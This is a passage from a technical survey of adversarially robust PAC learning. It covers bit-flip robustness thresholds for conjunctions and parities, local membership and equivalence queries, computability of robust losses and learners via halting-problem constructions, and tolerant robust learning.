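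Threshold functions on the number line show how much the choice of class matters. Each one outputs +1 from some threshold upwards and −1 below it. Suppose first that every threshold is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ and that the hypothesis's threshold t is inside the ball. The learner queries the target at t and at t − 2⁻ᵏ. If the answers are +1 and −1, the target's threshold is above t − 2⁻ᵏ and at most t. The only multiple of 2⁻ᵏ in this range is t, so the target equals the hypothesis. Any other pair of answers reveals a disagreement. If t − 2⁻ᵏ is outside the ball, the learner queries the lowest point of the ball instead. If t is outside the ball, one query at an end of the ball is enough.

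A uniform net would need many more queries because it doesn't use the form of the functions. For k = 10 and a ball from −1/8 to 1/8, each possible disagreement covers at least one interval of length 1/1,024, and the ball contains 256 such intervals, so the net would need more than 250 queries. Two queries are enough for threshold functions because their labels change only once.

Now let the threshold be any real number. Suppose the target equals the hypothesis and the learner has made finitely many queries. Let q be the largest queried point below t, or the lowest point of the ball if there is none. A target with a threshold halfway between q and t would have given the same answers, but it disagrees with the hypothesis from its threshold up to t. So no finite number of queries can confirm that the loss is 0. The same is true if thresholds must be fractions, since there are also fractions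 between q and t.

A grid guarantees that the number of queries is finite, but that number can still be large. For example, a class might contain the function that outputs −1 everywhere and, for each of 1,024 cells, a function that outputs +1 only on that cell. To confirm that the target is −1 everywhere, a learner has to query all 1,024 cells, because the target could output +1 on any cell it skips.

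Monotone conjunctions on n bits are much easier. The string of n ones always has the label +1. For each bit, the learner changes only that bit of the string to 0 and asks for the label, which is −1 if the bit belongs to the conjunction and +1 otherwise. After n queries, the learner has the target's formula and can output it as its hypothesis, with an exact-in-the-ball loss of 0 at every input. Many learners can't make these queries, which may lie anywhere in the input space.

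### Random examples without queries

When inputs are bit strings, an algorithm with membership queries can always compute the exact-in-the-ball loss. A learner that receives only random examples may not be able to, because the examples may contain no information about points the attacker can reach.

In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that if an attacker can flip a single bit of the input, trivial classes are the only ones that a learner can robustly learn from a polynomial number of random examples, whatever the distribution. A class is trivial if it contains at most two functions and these differ on every input. The result holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time.

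Their simplest example uses dictators, functions that output one fixed bit of the string. Let c₁ output the first bit and c₂ the second, and suppose that the first two bits of every example are equal. The proof has three steps:

1. Both functions give every example the same label, so no sample, however large, reveals which of them is the target.
2. The attacker can flip one of the first two bits. If an example starts with 11, for instance, the attacker changes it to 10, where c₁ outputs 1 and c₂ outputs 0. The robust risk of c₁ against c₂ is therefore 1.
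3. Wherever c₁ and c₂ disagree, any hypothesis disagrees with one of them. Its robust risks against c₁ and c₂ therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is at least one half.

If a fair coin flip determines the target, every learner has an expected robust risk of at least one half. Ordinary learning is easy here, because c₁ and c₂ both have an ordinary risk of 0. One membership query at a string that starts with 10 would identify the target.

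The same idea works for every non-trivial class. Such a class contains two functions that agree on one string and differ on another. If we change the first string into the second one bit at a time, some step goes from a string z on which they agree to a neighbour on which they differ. If the distribution produces only z, no sample separates the two functions, even though they differ on a string one bit flip away from z.

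The theorem doesn't depend on impossible inputs, because the published proof uses a distribution that gives every string a positive probability. This addresses the objection that the attack uses unnatural inputs. Gourdeau discusses an example of such inputs, in data where one feature duplicates another. A string in which the two copies differ doesn't represent a meaningful instance of the problem, so it may be unfair to require a correct label there.

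For two dictators, we can let each of the first two bits independently be 1 with probability 0.999999. With a probability of about 99.8%, 1,000 examples then all start with 11, so the learner can't tell the two functions apart, even though their robust risk against each other is more than 99.999%. More examples would eventually separate them, but the proof makes the rare values even rarer as n grows, so no polynomial number of examples is enough.

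This doesn't contradict a 2019 theorem by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro that classes of finite VC dimension are robustly learnable under the constant-in-the-ball loss. In the realizable setting, their learner can assume that every point in a ball has the label of its centre. Dictators violate that assumption whenever the attacker can flip the relevant bit.

### The threshold at log n flips

Some assumption about the distribution is therefore necessary. A distribution on strings is log-Lipschitz with parameter α if flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by at most a factor of α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. Independent bits that are each 1 with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 satisfy the condition with α = 3. The condition excludes the dictator example, in which a single flip can change the probability from positive to zero.

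For monotone conjunctions under log-Lipschitz distributions, a learner can tolerate on the order of log n flips. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of examples suffices up to this order. Above it, no polynomial number is enough, even under the uniform distribution. Gourdeau defines the "robustness threshold" of a class as the number of flips at which this change occurs.

The lower bound uses two conjunctions of length 2ρ with no bits in common. With ρ = 10, each outputs +1 on only about one in a million random strings (one in 2²⁰). In a sample of 363,000 examples, there is about an even chance that both conjunctions output −1 on every example, in which case the learner cannot tell which is the target. But more than half of random strings have at least 10 ones among the 20 bits of the second conjunction. The attacker can set the remaining bits, at most 10, to 1, so that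 the second conjunction outputs +1 while the first almost always still outputs −1. The robust risk of one conjunction against the other is therefore at least about one half, and the expected robust risk of any learner is at least about one eighth.

The number of examples in this argument grows almost like 4 to the power ρ. Gourdeau states the lower bound as 2 to the power κρ for any κ below 2, once ρ is large enough. The bound is a fixed power of n if ρ is a fixed multiple of log n, and it exceeds every fixed power of n if ρ grows faster than log n.

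For the upper bound, the standard learning algorithm is enough. It starts with the conjunction of all n bits and removes every bit that is 0 in some positive example. Its behaviour depends on the length of the target, as three cases with n = 1,000, ρ = 10 and uniformly random strings show:

- If the target has 10 bits, positive examples are common enough for the algorithm to find it exactly. The published bound gives about 20,300 examples for a confidence of 95%.
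- If the target has 100 bits, the algorithm probably never sees a positive example. This does no harm, because the attacker can turn a random string into a positive one only if it already has at least 90 ones among those 100 bits. The probability of this is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.
- If the target has 20 bits, positive examples are rare but the attacker can often reach one. The same bound then gives about 21 million examples.

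With 100 bits, the target outputs −1 throughout almost every ball. The hypothesis always contains all the bits of the target, so it also outputs −1 there, and the learner succeeds without identifying the target.

Results collected by Gourdeau show that the threshold varies between classes. A majority function here outputs +1 if at least half of its chosen bits are 1.

| Class | Distribution | Robustness threshold |
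|---|---|---|
| Any non-trivial class | arbitrary | 0 flips |
| Monotone conjunctions | log-Lipschitz | order of log n |
| Decision lists with conditions of fixed length | log-Lipschitz | order of log n |
| Parity functions | log-Lipschitz | n flips |
| Majority functions | uniform | n flips |
| Halfspaces | log-Lipschitz | open, at most order of log n |

Parity functions can be learned robustly against any number of bit flips, even though a single flip can change their label. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so under the uniform distribution any parity function with an ordinary risk below one half must be the target. An ordinary learner that outputs a parity function therefore finds the target exactly. However, two different conjunctions of 20 bits may disagree on only one or two strings in a million, so a random sample can easily contain none of those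 strings.

### Enough information, too little computing time

In the dictator case, extra computing time doesn't help because the examples don't contain the answer. Gourdeau and colleagues also construct problems in which the examples contain enough information but no efficient learner can use it. They build these problems from any class that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn in the ordinary sense.

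For an attacker who can flip k bits, the construction replaces every bit of a string x with 2k+1 copies and appends one more bit that contains the correct label of x. With k = 2, a string of 20 bits becomes one of 101 bits. The new target takes the majority in each block of copies and applies the original function to the resulting string. An ordinary learner can ignore the blocks and output the last bit.

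The attacker can flip the last bit but can't change the majority in any block, because that takes k+1 flips. The target is therefore constant on every ball around a data point, and the two robust losses are equal. Robust learning is possible with a number of examples proportional to (log N + log(1/δ))/ε, where N is the number of functions in the original class. But a robust learner must predict correctly even when the last bit is wrong, so it must learn the original function from the blocks. An efficient robust learner would therefore give an efficient ordinary learner for the original class, which contradicts the assumption.

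### Local membership queries

If random examples contain too little information, the learner can use membership queries, which ask for the target's label at a point the learner chooses. But some points may have no sensible label. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* cites a 1992 study by Baum and Lang in which a learning algorithm generated images of handwritten characters as queries, and the images often looked meaningless to the people who had to label them. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade therefore proposed local membership queries in 2013, which let the learner query only points within a distance λ of a training example.

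If λ is at least ρ, the learner can query every point in the ball around an example, but this takes too many queries when the number of flips is large. The open question was whether a much smaller, well-chosen set of queries would be enough for robust learning.

Conjunctions may also contain negated bits, as in "bit 1 is 1 and bit 2 is 0". For this class, under the uniform distribution and with ρ between 2 and n/4, *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* proves that 2^ρ examples together with 2^(ρ−1) local queries are not enough for robust learning. The result holds for every λ, and it extends to decision lists and halfspaces because both classes contain the conjunctions. The robustness threshold of conjunctions remains of order log n.

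The proof again uses two disjoint sets of 2ρ bits. For ρ = 10, each set has 20 bits. Each bit may appear plain or negated, so there are 2²⁰ conjunctions on each set and 2⁴⁰ pairs. A query answered −1 rules out only the one conjunction on each set that the queried string satisfies, so it rules out at most 2²¹ pairs. After 1,024 examples and 512 queries, all with the answer −1, at least 99.7% of the pairs remain possible. Within each remaining pair, the attacker can exploit the difference between the two conjunctions on almost half of all inputs.

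Larger query radii don't help because the learner doesn't know which strings to query. For monotone conjunctions, the string of n ones is always positive, and n queries near it reveal the target. When bits can be negated, the learner first has to find a positive string, and its queries are little better than random guesses. The proof doesn't cover monotone conjunctions, since there is only one for each set of bits. It is an open problem whether they can be learned with a number of local queries that grows more slowly than 2 to the power ρ.

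### Local equivalence queries

In a local equivalence query, the learner submits a hypothesis and a training point x to an oracle, an idealised source of answers. The oracle either confirms that the hypothesis and the target agree throughout the ball of radius λ around x or returns a point in that ball where they differ.

If λ is smaller than ρ, the learner can still fail. Let c₁ be the conjunction of the first ρ bits and c₂ the conjunction of the first ρ+1 bits, and suppose every example is the string of n zeros. Both functions output −1 on every string within λ flips of this one, so every truthful answer to a query is the same for both. With ρ flips, the attacker can set the first ρ bits to 1, after which c₁ outputs +1 and c₂ outputs −1. As with the dictators, the expected robust risk of any learner is at least one half, however many examples and queries it uses. *When are Local Queries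 Useful for Robust Learning?* extends this argument to every class with two functions that agree on some ball of radius λ but differ elsewhere.

If λ equals ρ, learning becomes possible for any distribution. To learn conjunctions, the algorithm starts with the conjunction of all 2n conditions (every bit and its negation), which always outputs −1. Each counterexample is a string on which the target outputs +1, so the algorithm can remove the conditions that the string violates, none of which belong to the target. Once the hypothesis agrees with the target on a ball, later removals preserve that agreement, so the algorithm needs at most 2n more queries than examples. For n = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 2,500 examples and 2,540 queries are enough for any ρ.

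In general, correcting the hypothesis on one ball can introduce an error on another. The bound on the number of queries is then the number of examples, m, times the largest number of mistakes that the underlying learning algorithm can make on any sequence of inputs. For halfspaces, the paper gives these bounds, up to constant and logarithmic factors:

| Halfspaces | Examples m | Queries |
|---|---|---|
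| Bit strings, whole-number weights and bias with absolute values adding up to at most W | (n + min(n, W) + log(1/δ))/ε | m · W² |
| Real inputs, Euclidean ball | (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε | no finite bound |
| Real inputs as above, attacker of precision r, all reachable points within distance B of the origin | (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε | m · B²/r² |

The n³ comes from the same kind of computation that decides the loss of two known halfspaces. Eliminating the quantifier from "there exists a point in the ball where the two halfspaces differ" leaves a formula whose size and degree bound the VC dimension of the loss. For the constant-in-the-ball loss, the paper cites a 2018 result by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal in which the number of examples grows only linearly with n.

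For real inputs, the number of queries has no finite bound, because halfspaces include thresholds on a line, where the sequence of counterexamples can continue forever if their precision is unlimited. With limited precision, the bound for B = 10 and r = 0.1 is about 10,000 queries per example.

These bounds count the learner's queries to the oracle, not the computation needed to answer them. When λ = ρ, the oracle returns the exact-in-the-ball loss at x, which the learner could not compute, and a counterexample if the loss is 1. The paper suggests approximating the oracle by simulating an attacker who searches for points where the hypothesis and target differ. This search can supply counterexamples, but finding none doesn't confirm that the two agree. When the target is constant on every ball, a verifier that computes the constant-in-the-ball loss can replace the oracle, and some learners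 need only that loss. For real thresholds inside the ball, no finite number of membership queries can replace a single confirmation that the hypothesis and target agree.

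## From a computable loss to a computable learner

A program that computes the robust loss checks one hypothesis at a time. Most classes contain infinitely many hypotheses, so a learner also has to decide when to stop checking and choose one. From here on, "loss" means the constant-in-the-ball loss.

### Computable PAC learning

Standard PAC theory treats a learner as a function from samples to hypotheses, whether or not a program can compute it. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues added the requirement that the learner be a program and that it output programs that halt on every input. This is called computable PAC (CPAC) learning, and it sets no limit on running time. An agnostic learner must halt on every sample, while a learner in the realizable setting only needs to halt on samples that some hypothesis in the class labels correctly. Most results also assume that the class is enumerable, which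 means that some program lists programs for all its hypotheses.

In ordinary PAC learning, a finite VC dimension is enough for a class to be learnable in both the realizable and the agnostic setting. With computable learners, however, some classes with two labels are CPAC learnable in the realizable setting but not in the agnostic one, as Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025) note in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*. Sterkenburg (2022) and Delle Rose and colleagues (2023) showed that agnostic CPAC learning is possible exactly when the effective VC dimension is finite. The effective VC dimension is the smallest k for which some program, given any k + 1 points, outputs a labelling of them that no hypothesis in the class produces.

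For thresholds on the number line, the effective VC dimension is 1. Given two points, the program outputs the labelling with +1 on the lower point and −1 on the higher one, which no threshold produces. A finite VC dimension guarantees that such a labelling exists, but not that a program can find it. For any finite number of labels, the 2025 paper proves the same equivalence with a computable version of the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two labels.

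### Searching through the class

In 2024, Gourdeau and colleagues added an attacker to this framework. They assume that the inputs are whole numbers, or anything else a program can list. Their basic positive result gives a proper robust learner in the realizable setting under four conditions:

- The class is enumerable.
- The robust loss is computable on the class.
- The class has a finite VC dimension.
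- The margin class has a finite VC dimension.

The margin class contains one set for each hypothesis h, the set of inputs x that the attacker can move to a point that h labels differently. For a threshold t and a ball of radius ρ, this set is the interval from t − ρ up to, but not including, t + ρ. These intervals all have the same length. Their VC dimension is 2 because an interval can contain both, either or neither of two nearby points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

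The learner goes through the list of hypotheses, computes the robust loss of each one at every training example, and outputs the first hypothesis whose losses are all 0. Suppose ρ = 0.2 and the sample consists of 0.3 with label +1 and −0.4 with label −1. A threshold has robust loss 0 on both examples if it is above −0.2 and at most 0.1. If the list of thresholds starts with 1/2, −1/2 and 0, the learner rejects 1/2 and −1/2 and outputs 0.

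The two dimensions ensure that a hypothesis that passes on the sample also does well on new inputs. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* proves that a sample size of order (D log D + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough, where D is the sum of the two dimensions. In the realizable setting some hypothesis always passes, so the search ends. If none passes, the search runs forever, because the learner can never rule out that a later hypothesis on the list will pass.

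Gourdeau and colleagues therefore distinguish three procedures for robust ERM by what they do when no hypothesis fits:

| Procedure | Some hypothesis has zero robust loss on the sample | No hypothesis does |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | outputs such a hypothesis | may run forever |
| Strong | outputs such a hypothesis | reports that there is none |
| Agnostic | outputs such a hypothesis | outputs a hypothesis with the smallest robust loss |

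Searching through the list gives only the weak procedure.

### A computable loss is not sufficient

For some classes, a program can compute every loss, but no program can perform the strong or agnostic procedure. In the example by Gourdeau and colleagues, an input is a pair (T, k), where T is a machine and k is a whole number. For each machine T and whole number j, the class contains a hypothesis hⱼ that outputs 1 on (T, 0), (T, 1), …, (T, j) and 0 everywhere else. The attacker can move (T, 0) to (T, k), or (T, k) to (T, 0), if T is still running after k steps.

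Suppose the input is (T, 0) with label 1, and T halts after 5 steps. The attacker can then reach (T, 1) to (T, 4). Hypothesis h₃ has loss 1 because it outputs 0 on (T, 4), while h₄ and all later hypotheses for T have loss 0. In general, a program can compute the loss of hⱼ by running T for j + 1 steps. The loss is 0 if T has halted by then and 1 if it hasn't. Hypotheses for other machines output 0 on (T, 0), so their loss is 1. Each check takes finitely many steps, but a hypothesis with loss 0 exists if and only if T halts.

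A proper agnostic learner would therefore solve the halting problem. Let every example be (T, 0) with label 1, so that only one sample of each size is possible. The lowest robust risk in the class is 0 if T halts and 1 if it doesn't. With ε = δ = 1/8, the learner must output a hypothesis with loss 0 whenever T halts. We could then decide whether T halts by running the learner on this sample and computing the loss of its output, which is 0 if and only if T halts. A realizable learner avoids the contradiction because it may run forever when T doesn't halt.

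Some classes have no agnostic CPAC learner even without an attacker, when the robust loss is the ordinary loss and always computable, but in this example ordinary learning is easy. The class and its margin class both have VC dimension 1, and a program can perform ordinary ERM by comparing finitely many candidates. The difficulty comes entirely from the perturbation sets, and it depends on the learner being proper. An improper learner could output the function that is 1 on every (T, k), which has loss 0 on this sample whether or not T halts.

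### A computable loss is not necessary

A learner can also succeed when the loss of some hypotheses is undecidable. Gourdeau and colleagues number the formulas of first-order logic and all possible proofs. The input (i, 0) stands for formula i, and (i, j) stands for proof j. The attacker can move (i, 0) to (i, j) if proof j proves formula i, and can always move (i, j) to (i, 0). A program can check whether a given proof proves a formula, but no program can decide, for every formula, whether a proof exists.

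Each hypothesis has two parameters, a and b, where b may be infinite. It outputs 1 on (i, j) if i < a, or if i = a and j ≤ b, and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis with a = i and b = 0 has loss 0 at (i, 0) with label 1 exactly if formula i has no proof, so its loss is not computable.

But a learner can ignore every hypothesis with a finite b, because replacing b with infinity never increases the robust loss. The replacement changes labels only on inputs (a, j). If the true label there is 1, the loss becomes 0. If the true label is 0, the loss was already 1, because the attacker can reach (a, 0), where both hypotheses output 1. The remaining hypotheses give all inputs with the same first number the same label. The attacker never changes the first number, so the robust loss of these hypotheses equals their ordinary loss, which is computable. On a finite sample, only finitely many values of a give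 different results, so the learner can compare them all, even in the agnostic setting.

Gourdeau and colleagues generalise this to any class in which each hypothesis has a substitute that is at least as good on every labelled input and has a computable loss. If the class of substitutes is robustly learnable by a program, so is the original class.

This example also helps clarify how the procedures for robust ERM are related. A strong procedure always yields an agnostic one, because a program can apply it to subsets of the sample, from largest to smallest, until it finds a hypothesis that fits one of them. That hypothesis makes the fewest robust errors on the full sample. If the loss is computable, an agnostic procedure also yields a strong one, because a program can check whether the smallest loss is zero.

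Without a computable loss, this converse can fail. Suppose a class has a single hypothesis whose loss is undecidable. An agnostic procedure can simply output that hypothesis, but a strong one would have to decide whether its loss is zero. The published paper reaches the same conclusion from the claim that a strong procedure implies a computable loss. The example with formulas and proofs refutes that claim. Its learner can compute the smallest robust loss on any sample and check whether it is zero, so a strong procedure exists even though the loss is not computable.

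### Classes that programs can learn only without an attacker

Gourdeau and colleagues give two examples of a class that no program can learn robustly, even though a program can learn it without an attacker and some function, computable or not, can learn it robustly. Both examples have decidable perturbation sets.

In one, not even an improper learner succeeds in the agnostic setting. For each formula there are three inputs:

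| Input | Label | Probability | Points the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | every proof |
| B | 1 | 1/6 | none |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | B, and every proof of the formula |

C always conflicts with B, because the attacker can move C to B and the two have different labels. If the formula has no proof, the lowest possible risk is 1/6, achieved by labeling B 0 and accepting an error on B. If it has a proof, C also conflicts with A, because the attacker can move both to the same point. The lowest possible risk is then 1/3, achieved by labeling B 1 and accepting an error on C. In either case, choosing the other label for B adds at least 1/6 to the risk. Any learner that comes within 1/7 of the lowest risk must therefore give B the risk-minimizing label, which shows whether the formula has a proof.

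The other counterexample concerns proper learners in the realizable setting. Each even number stands for a machine and each odd number for a number of steps. The attacker can move a machine to any odd number whose number of steps is enough for that machine to halt. A hypothesis outputs 1 on at most two even numbers and gives all odd numbers the same label. Suppose the data are a machine S with label 1 and a machine T with label 0, and at most one of them halts. The odd numbers must have label 1 if S halts and label 0 if T halts. By choosing their label, the learner predicts which machine halts, if either does.

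No program can make this prediction, even if either answer is acceptable when neither machine halts. If one could, we could write two machines with access to each other's program text. Both would run the predictor to find out which of them halts, and then the one it names would run forever while the other halts, so the prediction would be wrong. If the predictor never answered, both machines would run forever, but the predictor must give an answer in that case too.

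An improper learner can avoid the choice on these data. It outputs a program that, for each odd number, runs S for the corresponding number of steps and gives label 1 if S has halted and 0 otherwise. This program always halts and has robust loss 0 on both examples.

The robust loss is undecidable in both counterexamples, and proper learning in the realizable setting fails only because of this. The class of the machines S and T is enumerable, its VC dimension is 3, and its margin class has VC dimension 5, so if the loss were computable, a learner could succeed by searching through an enumeration of the class.

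### What follows from having a learner

A good learner can be used to perform robust ERM. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that robust ERM is computable in the agnostic setting if the loss is computable, a program is a proper agnostic robust learner for the class, and another program computes how many examples that learner needs.

The uniform distribution on a sample of three examples draws each one with probability 1/3. The risk of any hypothesis is then a multiple of 1/3, so a hypothesis within 1/4 of the best risk must have the best risk. If the learner needs 10 examples for ε = 1/4, the program runs it on all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, computes the robust loss of every output on the three examples, and keeps the output with the lowest loss. The learner succeeds on most sequences, so this output is a minimiser. If the learner works only in the realizable setting, the same method gives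 the weak procedure.

They also give a result for online learners, which receive inputs one at a time and predict each label before seeing it. In the realizable setting, a computable online learner with a fixed limit on its mistakes can use an oracle's counterexamples to correct its hypothesis, much as with local equivalence queries. The oracle compares the hypothesis only with the training example's label, so it decides the constant-in-the-ball loss for the learner. After finitely many corrections, the hypothesis has robust loss 0 on the whole sample, and if the margin class has finite VC dimension, it also does well on new inputs.

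Gourdeau and colleagues also proposed the computable robust shattering dimension as a candidate for the role of the effective VC dimension when there is an attacker. It is defined using pairs of inputs whose perturbation sets overlap, with one input in each pair labelled 0 and the other labelled 1. A choice selects one input from each pair, along with its label. The dimension is the smallest k for which a program, given any k + 1 suitable pairs, can output a choice that no hypothesis labels robustly.

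If a program can robustly learn a class and the perturbation sets are enumerable, this dimension is finite. The proof runs the learner on all small samples to find a choice on which it fails too often. No hypothesis in the class can fit that choice robustly, because otherwise the learner would have to succeed on it. But a finite dimension doesn't guarantee that a program can robustly learn the class. The class with inputs A, B and C has finite effective VC dimension, and this dimension is never larger than that, yet no program learns the class robustly.

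### Lipschitz scores: refining all hypotheses in parallel

For real inputs and Lipschitz scores, the search through a list can also run forever on a single hypothesis, because the refinement algorithm never halts on a tie. The remedy below, its limits and the bounded-parameter variant are direct calculations, not published results.

Suppose a program lists score functions f₁, f₂, f₃, …, each with a valid Lipschitz constant, and the list starts with z − 0.5, z − 0.1 and z. The earlier sample has 0.3 labelled +1 and −0.4 labelled −1, with ρ = 0.2. A learner that tests the functions on this sample one at a time rejects z − 0.5 because its score at 0.3 is negative. The worst-case score of z − 0.1 at 0.3 is exactly zero, so the learner refines its nets forever and never reaches z, which would pass.

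The learner can avoid this by working on all hypotheses in parallel. In each round it adds the next score function from the list, tests it on its coarsest net, and refines the net of each earlier undecided hypothesis once. It stops when some hypothesis has a certified loss of 0 on every example.

| Round | z − 0.5 | z − 0.1 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rejected | | |
| 2 | | undecided: smallest score 0.2, Lτ = 0.2 | |
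| 3 | | undecided: smallest score 0.1, Lτ = 0.1 | certified: smallest score 0.3, Lτ = 0.2 |

The parallel search halts whenever some hypothesis on the list has a strictly positive worst-case score at every training example. If the hypothesis in position i needs r nets, the search ends by round i + r − 1, no matter how many earlier hypotheses have ties. The output always has robust loss 0 on the sample.

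This condition is slightly stronger than having loss 0. A score of zero counts as −1, so a hypothesis can have a tie at a negative example and still have loss 0. The difference disappears if, for every score function f on the list, the list also contains f − η for arbitrarily small fractions η, as it does for networks with an adjustable output bias.

To see why, suppose f has loss 0 on the sample. Then f is positive on the balls around the positive examples, so it has a positive minimum there, and it is at most zero on the balls around the negative examples. Subtracting a positive fraction smaller than that minimum from f makes every worst-case score positive. The search therefore always halts in the realizable setting. Ties can make the loss of a particular hypothesis impossible to compute, but a learner can still find a good hypothesis.

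In the agnostic setting, the parallel search fails even without ties. Let T₁, T₂, … be a list of all machines. For each i, let fₖ equal 1 within 0.25 of i if Tᵢ halts within k steps, and −1 there otherwise. Straight lines connect these flat pieces, and the first piece extends to the left. Each fₖ has Lipschitz constant 4. With ρ = 0.1, its worst-case score at any whole number is 1 or −1, so the gap condition holds there and a program can compute every loss.

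Now let the sample be the single number i with label +1. Some fₖ has loss 0 on this sample if and only if Tᵢ halts. An agnostic procedure would have to output such an fₖ whenever one exists, so a program could solve the halting problem by checking the loss of the output. A program could do the same with a proper agnostic learner. This holds even though the VC dimension is at most 1 for the class and at most 2 for its margin class. The gap condition makes each check finite, but it doesn't limit how many hypotheses the learner has to check.

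A bound on the parameters can provide that limit. Suppose the class consists of the scores z − t for t between −1 and 1. Every t is within 0.05 of one of the 20 thresholds −0.95, −0.85, …, 0.95. If some t has a worst-case score of at least 0.1 at an example, the nearest of the 20 thresholds has a worst-case score of at least 0.05 there. For each of the 20, the learner computes the worst-case score at every example to within 0.02 and counts the example as certified if the computed score exceeds 0.02. It outputs the threshold with the most certified examples.

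This threshold makes at most as many robust errors on the sample as there are examples where the best t has a worst-case score below 0.1. The learner therefore halts on every sample, but the comparison counts its competitors' small positive scores as errors. The method extends to any class whose scores depend on finitely many bounded parameters with a known Lipschitz constant. The number of hypotheses to check grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which rules out modern neural networks.

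### Learning from real inputs without an attacker

The idea behind the parallel search also appears in work on the ordinary loss. *On computable learning of continuous features* (Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues, 2021) studies CPAC learning on real inputs and similar spaces. A computable classifier on a connected space is constant, so the inputs have to avoid the boundaries between labels. For thresholds, the paper allows only thresholds that a program can compute to any accuracy and only inputs that no program can compute, so no input equals a threshold.

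Their classes may contain a continuum of hypotheses, indexed by real numbers, for example. They prove that ERM is computable in the realizable setting whenever a program can compute labels from an index and an input. The learner searches a countable set of indices that come arbitrarily close to every other index, such as the fractions among the real numbers. If some hypothesis labels the whole sample correctly, the program reads only finitely many digits of its index to compute those labels, so any close enough index, including some fraction, also labels the sample correctly. Similarly, a positive worst-case score stays positive after a small enough change to the score function, but a tie may not remain a tie.

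They point out that the argument fails if labels are real numbers, because ties are then a problem again and a program may never detect that an empirical error is zero.

In the agnostic setting, a program can keep outputting the best hypothesis found so far. Its output changes only finitely often, but in general the program can't determine which change is the last. If it has the number of different labellings that the class produces on the inputs in the sample, it can stop once it has found them all. For thresholds and n distinct inputs, that number is n + 1.

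The same stopping rule works for a computable robust loss if a program can count the possible patterns of losses on the sample. No program can do this for the earlier class with inputs (T, k), because the single example (T, 0) with label 1 has two possible losses if T halts and only one if it doesn't.

Ackerman and colleagues also construct a computable learner for thresholds whose required sample size no program can compute. At certain sample sizes, which depend on when programs halt, the learner rounds its threshold very coarsely. A program that computed a sufficient sample size would determine a point after which certain programs could no longer halt. The assumption of a computable sample size, which allows a robust learner to be turned into a procedure for robust ERM, therefore excludes some computable learners.

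In their 2025 overview of related work, Gourdeau and colleagues list extensions of CPAC learning to continuous inputs, online learning and adversarial robustness. None of these extensions covers robust learning over the real numbers.

### Tolerant learning

Another approach gives the learner an easier standard to meet. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022) require the learner's robust risk at radius ρ to be within ε of the best risk in the class at the larger radius (1 + α)ρ. They argue that competing with the best risk at one radius is somewhat arbitrary, because people rarely know the right radius exactly. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) uses the same definition.

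Their results require a finite doubling dimension d, which means that 2ᵈ balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball. They also require a way to draw random points from a ball. Their simpler algorithm assumes that the lowest robust risk in the class at the larger radius is zero:

1. Replace each training input with a random point from the ball of radius (1 + α)ρ around it, and keep the label.
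2. Run an ordinary learner on the new sample to get a hypothesis h.
3. To label an input z, take the majority label of h in the ball of radius αρ around z.

The algorithm never evaluates a robust loss. The majority vote turns a low average error into robustness. On the number line with ρ = 1 and α = 0.1, the large ball has length 2.2 and the small one has length 0.2, which is 1/11 as long. If h is wrong on at most 1/33 of the large ball, it is wrong on at most 1/3 of any small ball inside it, so the majority label is correct at every point the attacker can reach. The ordinary learner has to be accurate enough that h meets this 1/33 bound for most inputs.

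With VC dimension v, the number of examples required is at most of order

(v + log(1/δ))/ε · (1 + 1/α)^(ζd),

where ζ is a constant that depends on the kind of space. For Euclidean balls in n dimensions and α = 0.1, the last factor is about 11ⁿ. This is 121 in two dimensions and about 10⁸¹⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

If ordinary ERM is computable, so are steps 1 and 2, given the random points. Step 3 takes an average over infinitely many points, which a program can estimate by sampling. When the share of wrong labels is at most 1/3, a number of samples proportional to log(1/δ) gives the correct majority with probability at least 1 − δ. The resulting predictor is randomised and has a small probability of being wrong, so it isn't a CPAC predictor in the strict sense.

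Ashtiani and colleagues show that their method can fail without tolerance. Suppose the data are at −1 and 1 with different labels, and the attacker can move each point by any distance less than 1. Only a threshold at exactly 0 has zero robust loss. Their method would find it only if a random perturbation landed exactly on 0, which has probability zero.

A more complex algorithm replaces the exponential factor with a much smaller one. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

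(v · ζd · ln(1 + 1/α) + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples in the realizable setting, and the same expression with ε² instead of ε in the agnostic setting. For d = 784 and α = 0.1, the product d · ln(1 + 1/α) is about 1,880. The algorithm combines many hypotheses by boosting, a method that trains each new hypothesis mainly on the errors of the earlier ones. The combined error falls exponentially with the number of hypotheses, so relatively few are enough to make the majority vote correct at every reachable point. A small part of the sample determines all of them, which is why the result carries over to new inputs.

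These are bounds on the number of examples, and the agnostic one doesn't come with a program for learning. Its proof starts by selecting the largest part of the sample that some hypothesis labels robustly at the larger radius. For the scores fₖ built from machines, selecting this part of even a one-example sample would solve the halting problem. A different method might still achieve tolerant agnostic learning, especially with an improper learner.

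A proper learner can also benefit from tolerance. Ashtiani and colleagues report a later result by Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, that a simple modification of robust ERM learns certain "regular" classes from a number of examples polynomial in both the VC dimension and the doubling dimension. The learner still has to do that minimisation, so it again matters whether the loss and the search are computable.

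Raman, Subedi and Tewari, in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, change the loss instead of the comparison. Let p be the probability that a random perturbation of x gets the wrong label, and let β be a small threshold. If the loss is 1 whenever p exceeds β and 0 otherwise, proper learning can still fail for classes of VC dimension at most 1. But if the loss is p/β, capped at 1, ordinary minimisation on the sample works for every class of finite VC dimension. The number of examples is at most of order

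(v · L² · ln(L/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where L = 1/(2β). For β = 0.01, L² is 2,500.

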